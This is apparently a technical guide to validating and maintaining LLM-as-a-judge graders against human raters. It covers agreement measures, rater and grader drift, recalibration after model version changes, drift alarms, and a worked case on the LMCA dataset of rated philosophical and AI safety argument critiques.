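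Two or three experienced graders had scored each student essay, and three biologists with doctorates had scored each answer to a set of biology questions. The nonexperts were three administrative assistants for the essays and, for the biology questions, three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology. The automated grader was GPT-4.1 with a single rubric in its instructions.

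| Average error, as a share of the scale | GPT-4.1 | Nonexperts |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.187 |

GPT-4.1's advantage was statistically significant on the 141 essays that both scored. The larger gap in biology shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for differences between individual graders. The human sample was also small, with three nonexperts per task. Their instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of AI tools, so AI may have influenced some of their scores.

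The study supports RAND's advice to consider automated graders where a team would otherwise hire nonexperts. To estimate how much the graders could still improve, readers would need to know how closely the experts agreed with each other. An average error of 0.12 could be close to the best possible if the biologists often disagreed, or well short of it if they rarely did.

### Offsets and PRMSE

Correlation ignores a constant difference between a grader's scores and those of its human raters. A grader can separate good memos from bad as widely as people do and still be too lenient about all of them. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, therefore use one measure for how widely a grader separates good work from bad and another for how far its judgments are from people's overall.

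Quadratic weighted kappa does fall when there is an offset. The research review *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) uses it as the main measure of agreement. Uto gives an approximation:

weighted kappa ≈ correlation × 2 × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + gap²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and the gap is the difference between their averages. The standard deviation is 1 for the memo team's uncorrected grader and 2 for the reference scores, and the gap is 0.7, so weighted kappa is about 0.76 × 4 / 5.49, or 0.55.

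Kappa still counts the raters' random errors against the grader. PRMSE, a measure from automated essay scoring, removes them. The name stands for proportional reduction in mean squared error, and the definition is

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting true scores / variance of true scores)

A perfect grader gets 1, one that gives every memo the average true score gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. Nobody can observe the true scores, but if the raters' errors are independent of the grader's, the raters' errors add the same known amount to the fraction's numerator and denominator. The memo team can subtract that amount, 0.75, from each. The variance of the true scores is then 4.00 − 0.75, or 3.25.

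| Grader's scores | Average squared difference from reference scores | After subtracting 0.75 | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2.45 | 1.70 | 0.48 |
| Minus 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| Corrected with the straight line | 1.69 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

All three versions have the same correlation with the reference scores, so correlation alone would hide everything the team gained from calibration.

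PRMSE also lets the team compare the grader with one or more human raters. If each were given its own straight-line correction, a single rating would have a PRMSE of 0.59 and the mean of two ratings would have 0.74. The calibrated grader therefore predicts a memo's true score better than a single rating does and slightly worse than the mean of two.

Unlike correlation, PRMSE doesn't depend on how many people rated each memo. If the team checked the calibrated grader against single ratings, the correlation would fall from 0.76 to about 0.65, but PRMSE would still be about 0.71. Some memos still need at least two independent ratings, or the team can't estimate the rating error that PRMSE subtracts. With few such memos, the estimate is rough, and PRMSE can come out above 1.

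### Errors that the grader and the raters share

Agreement ceilings and PRMSE assume that raters' errors are independent. Uto warns that if raters share a bias, even an ideal grader may fall short of the predicted ceiling. A grader with the same bias can still reach it, so correcting agreement for rater error would rate the biased grader above the unbiased one.

Take the earlier example in which soundness accounts for 3.00 points of the true scores' variance and fluent prose for 1.00. Suppose a grader judges soundness with an error variance of 3.00 and ignores the prose. The team then tunes it to match the raters, and it learns to reward prose exactly as they do:

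| Grader | Correlation with raters' true scores | Correlation with soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| After tuning | 0.76 | 0.65 |

These correlations are already free of the raters' random error. Agreement rose substantially while the grader became worse at judging soundness.

The speaking test shows how easily this could happen. Uehara compared the five fluency measurements, without the language model's score, with the panel's ratings of other qualities. The measurements had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of how logical the speaker was, although none of them reflects the meaning of what the speaker said. The average rater's correlation with the panel was between 0.57 and 0.62 on each of the ten qualities. Judged only by agreement with the panel, software that mostly measures pauses would seem to rate logic better than the average trained rater does.

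Fluent learners may really be more logical on average, since people with better English can express more complicated ideas. The raters may also have let fluency influence their scores for logic. In either case, the measurements were no longer positively correlated with logic once Uehara accounted for each speaker's overall score. The correlation fell to −0.17, while the correlation with fluency was still 0.44. A team with ratings for several qualities can run the same check on its own grader.

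Length causes a similar problem. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained several models on medical data, and the models' answers became longer. One model gained 10.0 points on HealthBench, but only 4.6 after an adjustment for length. Another model's 3.5-point gain became a 3.3-point loss. The adjustment may go too far, because a complete medical answer sometimes has to be long. Agreement with physicians wouldn't show whether the gains were real if the physicians also overrated long answers.

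The memo team could give its raters and its grader two versions of each memo, one padded with repetition. If the raters and the grader both score the padded versions higher, some of their agreement comes from a shared mistake. Controlling for length statistically takes less work, but it can't separate padding from useful detail.

Low agreement can be misleading too. In the comparison of medical answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, an advanced OpenAI model, agreed with the unanimous clinicians less (kappa 0.40) than any of the smaller open models did (0.45 to 0.59). It may be a poor judge of medical answers, or it may have noticed problems that the clinicians missed. To find out, researchers could have other clinicians check the disputed answers against treatment guidelines, without knowing which answer the model or the first clinicians preferred.

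## Keeping the calibration valid when raters, graders or tasks change

Three months after calibration, the grader's average score for new memos has fallen from 7.0 to 6.5. The team's AI system may be writing worse memos, the provider of the language model may have updated it, or people may be asking for memos on harder subjects. If the team has recalibrated with new raters in the meantime, the change of raters alone could have moved its corrected average.

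### Four reasons a score can move

Each cause leaves a different pattern, provided that the team kept some old memos and a list of the topics it used before:

| What changed | Grader re-scores old memos | Raters re-score old memos | Grader scores new memos on old topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Same | Same | Moves |
| The raters | Same | Moves | Same |
| The grader | Moves | Same | Moves |
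| The mix of memos | Same | Same | Same |

The old memos are fixed texts, so changes to the AI system can't affect them. If the grader now scores them differently, the grader has changed.

Several causes can act at once, and the sizes of the changes help to separate them. Suppose the overall average has fallen by 0.5 points. The grader now scores the old memos 0.3 points lower than it did, and its average for new memos on the old topics has also fallen by 0.3. The grader's new strictness explains that 0.3-point fall, so the system is probably writing as well as before. The other 0.2 points come from the change in the mix of topics. For example, if economics memos average 7.6 and biology memos 5.6, a shift from 30% biology to 40% lowers the average from 7.0 to 6.8.

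The team can remove this effect by reweighting the new memos to match the old proportions, but only for features it has recorded, so it should store each memo's subject, length and source from the start. The fixed list of topics avoids the problem altogether, as long as developers don't tune the system on those topics.

### Drift within raters

Mignemi and colleagues point out that raters can change their standards as they learn, tire or adapt to the work. Testing companies try to prevent this by giving raters a short test before a shift. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied whether raters need this test every day. Forty-six experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays from one of two types of writing task. The effect of the first day's test lasted through at least three days of scoring, and testing less often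 seemed unlikely to reduce accuracy. However, the mix of good and bad essays differed from what raters see in live work, and the results may depend on the type of task. They also may not apply to new raters, who may forget the standard sooner.

Time away from scoring seems to matter more. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that GRE raters were less accurate in live scoring after a longer gap between sessions. Finn, Arslan and Walsh (2020), in *Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process*, connect this kind of decline to forgetting, since raters rely on what they remember of the rubric and their training. The memo team could therefore schedule tests by how long each rater has been away, rather than on fixed dates. A rater who scores memos every day might take a test twice a week, but one who has been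 away for two weeks should take a test before scoring again.

These tests compare each rater with an answer key. To find out whether the whole panel has moved, the team can mix old memos into the current work and have raters score them again without knowing which ones are old. By the pilot's estimates, the noise in a single rating has a variance of 0.75, so the difference between a rater's two scores for the same memo has a variance of 1.5. If each of the six raters re-scores 30 memos, the standard error of the average change is

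√(1.5 / 180) ≈ 0.09

The team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a point, at a cost of 45 hours.

This assumes that the raters have forgotten their first scores. If they remember 40% of them and repeat those, a real shift of 0.5 points will look like 0.3. The team can avoid this by giving each rater memos that colleagues scored the first time. If all six raters contribute equally to the old and the new scores, their differences in severity cancel out, but their disagreements about particular memos remain and raise the smallest shift the team could reliably detect to about 0.4 points.

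The team should choose the old memos at random. Memos picked for their surprisingly high scores would tend to score closer to the mean the second time, even if no rater had changed.

### A stricter reviewer joins

Changes of reviewers can distort a trend more than drift does. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that interviews job candidates by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using nine groups of checks such as reply delays and audio quality. Reviewer A worked almost alone until late May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. On interviews from the same batches, his scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below hers.

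Suppose the interviewer improves by 0.40 standard deviations just as Reviewer B takes over half the work:

| | Reviewer A's average | Reviewer B's average | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he joins | 0.00 | none | 0.00 |
| After he joins | 0.40 | −0.39 | 0.005 |

Both reviewers saw the improved system, but the overall average barely moves. In general,

change in raw average = change in the system + change in the reviewer's share × his difference in severity

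Here the last term is 0.5 × −0.79, or about −0.40.

Something very close to this happened when Reviewer B scored 43% of the 10 August batch, which lowered its average by 0.34 standard deviations. The raw average was only 0.13 higher than in the 9 May batch, before he joined, while the average adjusted for reviewers was 0.48 higher. Over the whole period, the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 but the raw scores showed practically no trend, so a manager who looked only at the raw averages would have concluded that months of engineering work had achieved nothing.

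The adjustment is possible only because the two reviewers' work overlapped. If Reviewer A had left the day Reviewer B arrived, the firm could not have told from the scores whether the reviewer was stricter or the interviewer was worse. The method also requires the firm to assign interviews within a batch without regard to their difficulty. If Reviewer B had received the harder interviews, he would have looked stricter than he was.

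Using one correction for all nine groups of checks would not have worked either, because Reviewer B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than Reviewer A on delays but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation. He was also less likely to report a critical failure. The largest gaps were on checks that required a judgment of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. The two reviewers nearly agreed on whether the video had frozen.

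The gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches that both scored, which is more variation than chance alone would easily produce. Judging from Zhang and Esposito's figures, the gap typically differed from its average by about 0.1, after allowing for sampling error. A difference of that size shifts a batch's adjusted average by about 0.05 when Reviewer B scores half the batch. This is small compared with a rise of 0.53, but it could matter to someone comparing two neighbouring batches.

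A larger uncertainty is whether both reviewers became more lenient together. If they did, the gap between them would stay the same, and the adjusted scores would rise even if the interviewer hadn't improved. Reviewer A's scores also rose, but that doesn't settle the question, because her own standard may have moved. Zhang and Esposito assume it didn't, but they don't test this. They could have tested it directly by having both reviewers score some of the March recordings again in August, mixed in with new ones.

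Some outside evidence fits a real improvement, as support tickets about interviews fell by roughly 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But the mix of candidates was also changing. Software jobs rose from 17% of the firm's interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. The scored recordings included no information about the job or the candidate, so the researchers couldn't reweight them to match the earlier mix.

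### How long an evaluation stays current

Even an accurate evaluation describes the system as it was on a particular date. Zhang and Esposito estimate how quickly that description goes out of date from movement in the adjusted scores that the firm's log of software releases doesn't explain. If the uncertainty just after an evaluation has variance P and the unexplained weekly movement has variance q, then after s weeks the variance is P + q × s. It reaches the square of some important difference, D, when

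s = (D² − P) / q

D is 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change observed around a release, so D² is 0.040. The weekly movement had a standard deviation of 0.086, so q is about 0.0074, and P was about 0.003. This gives (0.040 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or 5 weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as D had happened.

The 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, so the figure is of little use to other teams. The scores also moved in a few jumps rather than gradually. One jump in late May matched no entry in the log, and when the model treats that jump separately, it estimates no weekly movement in the remaining periods. A firm in this position might do better to look for the cause of the jump than to rely on a five-week schedule.

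The best interval between evaluations also depends on costs. When each evaluation is precise compared with the movement between evaluations, the rule is

interval = √[2 × cost of an evaluation / (cost of error × q)]

where the cost of error is what the firm loses each week by being wrong by one unit, and being wrong by half a unit costs a quarter as much. Zhang and Esposito had no figures for these costs and didn't calculate an interval. For the memo team, suppose that an evaluation takes 75 hours of rating, that being wrong by a full point costs the equivalent of 150 hours a week, and that quality moves by about 0.1 points a week, so q is 0.01. The interval is then √(150 / 1.5), or 10 weeks. If quality moved twice as fast, it would be 5 weeks.

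The formula covers only unannounced changes. After a known change to the system, the team should run an evaluation even if none is scheduled.

### New versions of the grader

Sunkavalli's comparison of 12 language models covered 2,377 essays, including 1,400 in English, and examined five version changes on the Brazilian essays. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of model. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point Brazilian scale. On the four sets of English essays, they were 15 to 33% of the scoring range apart, while the two trained raters of each set differed by about 1% on average.

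All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance could explain:

| Version change | Shift in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | Unclear |

The shifts went in different directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a team can't assume that a newer model will be stricter or correct for an upgrade by subtracting a standard amount. Sunkavalli used all the models through one online service, so changes in the service's software may have contributed to the shifts.

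To detect a shift, a team can have both versions score the same essays and test whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of catching each of the four larger shifts. Catching the 19-point shift reliably took about 100. For a chosen shift, the approximate number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection is

(2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / shift)²

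If the difference between two grader versions' scores for the same memo has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the memo team needs about 31 memos to detect an average shift of 0.3 points and 71 to detect one of 0.2. The team can do this check without new human ratings, but it needs human reference scores to learn whether the new version is more or less accurate.

Those reference scores also allow the team to recalibrate. In Sunkavalli's tests on essays not used for calibration, the typical error of an uncalibrated model was 191 points. Subtracting the average offset reduced it as follows:

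| Human-scored essays used for calibration | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

A straight-line correction fitted on 100 essays reached 154, which was not clearly better. Most of the benefit came from the first ten essays, and the disagreements over particular essays remained. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before calibration. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, still far too many errors for a decision about a student.

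Recalibration works much better for an average. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two groups of equally good essays, its average score would have appeared to fall by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline almost exactly on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

Several of Sunkavalli's preregistered predictions were wrong. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases, though he had expected version changes to shift severity without affecting agreement, so that a team monitoring agreement would miss them. A team could therefore monitor agreement instead, but with 20 essays this had only a 77% chance of catching even the 133-point shift, and it wouldn't show how much to correct the scores.

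He also expected a correction for severity to change which models agreed best with people, but none of the reversals he found was larger than chance could produce, though his test could have missed small ones. Contrary to another prediction, no model was as accurate as a second trained rater on three of the four English sets. The models seemed to show more halo than trained raters, but the margin only just met his criterion, and the result reversed when he compared people and models on the same essays and sub-scores. He regards the question as open.

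Changing the rubric can matter as much as changing the model. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same essays, the models' severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. If the memo team rewrites its rubric or starts grading a different kind of document, it needs a new correction even if it keeps the same grader.

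### When recalibration can't repair the change

An offset is the easiest change to correct. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that a new version of a judge model can also put items in a different order or stop distinguishing between them. They compared consecutive versions of three open models on 348 machine learning research proposals, using model files that were fixed for the study.

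The newer Qwen model was mainly more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma model was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third, so no single offset could correct both. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

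Mistral's average had also moved, but adjusting it back to the old level would have left 93% of the proposals tied. Even for Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line correction explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems in order, using about 200 calls to the models on a set of anchor items:

| Warning sign | What to do |
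|---|---|
| More than half the scores are identical, or good and flawed items barely differ | Don't use the new version |
| The two versions' rankings agree less than each version's rankings agree with its own on a second run | Re-score everything with the new version, or keep the old one |
| More than 10% of items cross the cutoff | Recalibrate |

They chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the rule's success on the original three models is unsurprising. They then tested the fixed rule on two more pairs of models, and it indicated that recalibration was needed both times. For one pair, the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, they also scored a larger set of proposals. Recalibration helped there, but it still left disagreement at the cutoff on 19% of proposals, down from 33%.

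### Setting an alarm threshold

A team that tests its grader for drift every week at the usual 5% level will probably raise at least one false alarm in a year. If the tests are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a similar test after every new anchor score on simulated streams of 1,200 AI answers. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

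The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year at 5%, each weekly test can have only about a 0.1% chance of one, so the team ignores any shift smaller than about 3.3 standard errors. This works if the team decides beforehand how many tests it will run.

Li uses a method that allows a team to look as often as it likes. It works like a series of bets that the grader has changed:

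1. Start with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. Each time the grader re-scores an anchor item, compare the gap between its score and the human score with the average gap at the start.
3. Multiply the money by 1 + bet × (new gap − average gap), choosing the size of the bet from earlier results only.
4. Raise the alarm if the money reaches a fixed amount, such as 100.

If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the team continues. If the grader has become more lenient, the bets win on average. With a bet of 2 and gaps that are all 0.05 above the old average, the money grows by 10% each time and passes 100 after 49 items. Li ran ten series at once to look for leniency and harshness in each of five qualities. Each series has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the total chance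 is at most 10%.

The number of anchor scores strongly affects whether the method detects a change in the grader. Li tested a real change between two versions of Google's Gemini, which raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchor items and one re-scored after every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated streams, typically after about 100 re-scored anchors. With 50 anchor items and one re-scored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four. On a second data set of summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 streams with the larger anchor set.

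Too few anchor scores can also lead a team to mistake a change in the grader for a decline in the AI system. In another simulation, the grader became much harsher while the system stayed the same. With the smaller anchor set, the alarm for falling quality went off well before the alarm for a changed grader, and the method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 streams, compared with none with the larger set. A team that sees scores fall should therefore finish re-scoring its anchor set before looking for a fault in the system.

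### A maintenance routine

For the memo team, the routine could look like this:

1. **Pin the version.** Use a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and save the version, the instructions and the settings with every score.
2. **Re-score the anchor set.** Have the grader score 20 anchor memos every week, and all 200 whenever anyone changes the model or its instructions.
3. **Keep raters overlapping.** Have at least one rater from the previous period score part of every batch, and assign memos to raters at random.
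4. **Re-score old memos blind.** Every quarter, mix 30 old memos into each rater's work.
5. **Set the thresholds in advance.** Decide how large a shift will trigger an alarm, and what will happen next.
6. **Recalibrate before joining scores.** After a change of grader, fit a new correction before putting old and new scores on the same chart.

Pinning the model version reduces surprises but doesn't prevent them. The firm that Zhang and Esposito studied used fixed version names, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the provider had updated the models behind those names. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew one of the 12 models from his account partway through, and he had no English scores from it. The memo team should therefore save the grader's score for every anchor memo while the version is still available, because the team may not be able to run the old and new versions side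 by side.

The Center for Assessment lists three responses to raters who fall below the threshold: retraining them, re-scoring their work or dismissing them. The team should also look back to the last check the rater passed, because any memo she has scored since then may need a second rating.

If the team adjusts each new version of the grader to match the previous one, errors accumulate. If each adjustment has a standard error of 0.1 points, the total standard error after nine adjustments is √9 × 0.1, or 0.3 points. Calibrating every version directly against the human reference scores prevents this accumulation.

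Human scores from different periods also need to be linked to each other. Linacre, Marr and Myford (1996), in *Reader Calibration and Its Potential Role in Equating*, estimated the severity of essay readers within and across two sessions of an English writing test, as a first step toward putting the scores on one scale. This relies on readers who took part in both sessions, and *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that raters often change between sessions. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* extends the model so that each rater's severity can vary over time. But if all raters drift in the same direction, the team still needs to re-score old memos to detect it.

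### How an anchor set wears out

An anchor set becomes a little less useful with each use, because raters start to recognise the memos, especially unusual ones, and the blind check then understates their drift. It helps to show each rater an old memo only once or twice, and to remove dates and references to events that would give away the memo's age.

The grader can also become too closely fitted to the anchor memos. Once someone has edited the grader's instructions after reading its mistakes on these memos, they become tuning memos, and the team can no longer use them to measure its accuracy. The team can still use them to check whether the grader has changed since last week, because that check only compares its current scores with its earlier ones.

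Publishing the anchor set adds another risk, since a future model may have been trained on the memos and their scores. Sunkavalli checked for this by giving models the openings of public essays and asking them to continue. He found no sign that any model had memorised the essays, but he calls the test weak.

Finally, the tasks change. An anchor set of short economics memos is little help in checking a grader that now reads long biology memos. Zhang and Yang's results show how far off such a set can be, although their anchor items differed from the rest by design and not by age. Gemma's new version was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchor items and 0.11 on a broader set of proposals, so the anchor items overstated the shift. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, they understated it, with a shift of 0.45 on the anchor items and 0.73 on the broader set.

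The memo team could replace 50 of its 200 anchor memos every quarter with memos drawn at random from current work. Getting three ratings for all 50 new memos would take 37.5 hours a quarter. Consecutive sets would share 150 memos, and the whole set would be new after a year. The retired memos would still be useful for training raters.

The new reference scores also have to be on the old scale. If the blind check shows that raters have become 0.3 points stricter, the team can add 0.3 to the scores of the 50 new memos. But it should first ask the raters why they now score the old memos lower. They may have learned to spot a kind of mistake they used to miss, in which case the old scores need correcting. The team would then have to re-score the remaining old anchor memos and recalculate its earlier averages, or start a new series and stop comparing it with the old one.

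## A worked case: expert ratings of philosophical and AI safety arguments

Unlike the memo example, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a real dataset, and it covers subjects where checking is even harder. It contains texts that defend a position in philosophy, decision theory, politics or AI safety, critiques of those texts, and human ratings of the critiques. Its creators use it to test how well language models judge arguments. Nobody can look up whether people have free will or which moral theory is right, so the ratings have to serve as the standard.

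*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can judge an argument more easily than its conclusion, especially when they know what it is replying to. For example, some critics object that utilitarianism fails if utilities can be infinite. This is a fair reply to someone who defends utilitarianism in all cases, but almost irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite cases. Two raters can agree on that even if only one is a utilitarian.

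### Seven scores for each critique

One text in LMCA claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another puts the "ought" in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true includes calling her moral beliefs true. Emery Cooper, LMCA's main rater, scored the two critiques from 0 to 1 on each dimension:

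| Dimension | What the rater judges | "Ought" in first premise | "Ought" in second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | The share that adds nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
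| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 1 |

The first critique fails because a report of someone's belief is a factual claim, even when the belief is a moral one. The critique sounds right, though, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave it an overall score of 0.9.

Centrality and strength together measure how much a critique reduces the reader's confidence in a position. Suppose a text gives X and Y each an independent 50% chance and argues that either would be enough for Z, which makes Z 75% likely. Refuting X would lower this to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique is only half convincing, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes about 17% of the position. Raters often can't decide whether a critique attacks a central claim weakly or a minor one strongly, so Cooper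 and her co-authors compare only the product of the two scores. Raters start from this product to set the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

The data set has grown by about half since the paper. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the newer version:

| | Paper, September 2025 | Release, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
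| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Cooper rated | 946 | 1,445 |
| Ratings per critique | 1.53 | 1.46 |

The paper said that more critiques would probably be rated or checked twice. Ratings from people other than Cooper rose from 512 at the time of the paper to about 695 by August 2026, but the number of critiques grew faster. Even if each of those 695 ratings went to a different critique, about 766 of the 1,461 critiques would have a score from Cooper alone.

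### The rating test

To find out how much the ratings depended on the rater, the team randomly drew 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them. Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23, so each critique had between four and six raters.

No rater saw the others' scores before giving their own. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, and she had rated many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. The other raters usually knew they were rating test items, which may have made them more careful.

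The raters then discussed and revised their scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and spent more time doing so in writing. They were told to change a score because of a point about the critique, never just because others disagreed.

Cooper and her co-authors measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted loss:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

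Each term is the absolute difference between the two ratings, and 0 means a perfect match. If the human rater finds a critique very unclear, only clarity and the overall score count. For the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4's loss against Cooper is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1, or 0.73, and Nguyen's is 0.045.

On the rating test, the team used the average of everyone's final scores as the standard:

| Distance from the final average | All 52 critiques | The 23 that everyone rated |
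|---|---|---|
| First ratings, closest to furthest rater | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Final ratings, closest to furthest rater | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 ± 0.031 | 0.153 ± 0.036 |

Every human rater's first scores were closer to the final average than GPT-5's were, although the margins of error on the smaller set are as large as 0.073. The comparison somewhat favours the human raters because they, unlike GPT-5, could influence the final average. Each rater's final score is part of that average, and a rater who persuaded the others in the meetings would have pulled it toward her first opinion.

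The drop in disagreement from first to final ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because raters who have talked for eight hours are no longer independent. It does show that the raters could explain most of their differences to one another. Large gaps most often arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Large gaps in correctness ratings often arose because raters misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true, and these were usually easy to settle.

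After discussion, no two raters differed by more than 0.3 on the vast majority of the critiques that had caused large disagreements. That is still a sizeable gap on a scale where 0.5 means a significant problem for the position and 0 means no real problem. Three disagreements stayed larger:

- On one critique, raters kept finding each other's interpretations implausible.
- Another attacked the claim that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. It compared a person born without legs to one whose government removed them at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, because they differed on how compelling the comparison was.
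- The last replied to a proposal for compulsory ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods by appealing to people's right to choose where they live. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70. Raters couldn't agree on whether someone making the proposal would already have taken that objection into account.

### The ceiling and current scores

A useful check on any model is whether a second person would have come closer to Cooper. Cooper and her co-authors compared both with her first ratings:

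| Second rater | Shared critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three did better than GPT-5. A perfect grader should do better still.

LMCA now uses a simpler score, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Based on the agreement between raters, the August release estimates that a perfect grader would score about 85. By the ceiling formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.85², or 0.72, for the reference scores. The true ceiling is probably lower for critiques that only Cooper rated and higher for those with several raters. The estimate is too high if it draws on scores that raters revised after talking to each other.

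The LMCA score makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the same researchers publish. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and 20% from DTBench, a set of decision theory questions with correct answers. A perfect model should score about 85 on LMCA and about 100 on the other two, so the ceiling for the index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100).

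As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 ± 2.1. To reach that score, it would have needed at least 56 on LMCA, even with 100 on both of the other tests. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA score was still well below the ceiling, and they loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling around August 2027.

A constant offset doesn't affect correlation, so even a correlation close to 0.85 wouldn't make a model's scores usable as they stand. In the 2025 tests, only a few leading models predicted the overall scores with a smaller squared error than someone would get by giving every critique the data set's average, a little over 0.3. A team that wanted to reject critiques below 0.5 would have to calibrate the model first.

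### A grader trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment that used LMCA to train a grader instead of just testing one. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 produced a rating of 7.4. Training moved the probabilities toward a bell curve around the human score, so it penalized small errors less than large ones.

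The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate grader on each split. They measured how often a grader put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily if the human scores were further apart. All five graders beat the original model on their test sets. On average, they closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that the researchers prompted but didn't train.

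Training made the model much less likely to give weak critiques high scores. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower. The original model gave them 0.72 on average and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above, along with 10% of the 42 equally weak human-written critiques. After training, it scored none in either group that high. With only 58 model-written critiques, the true rate for that group could still be about 5%.

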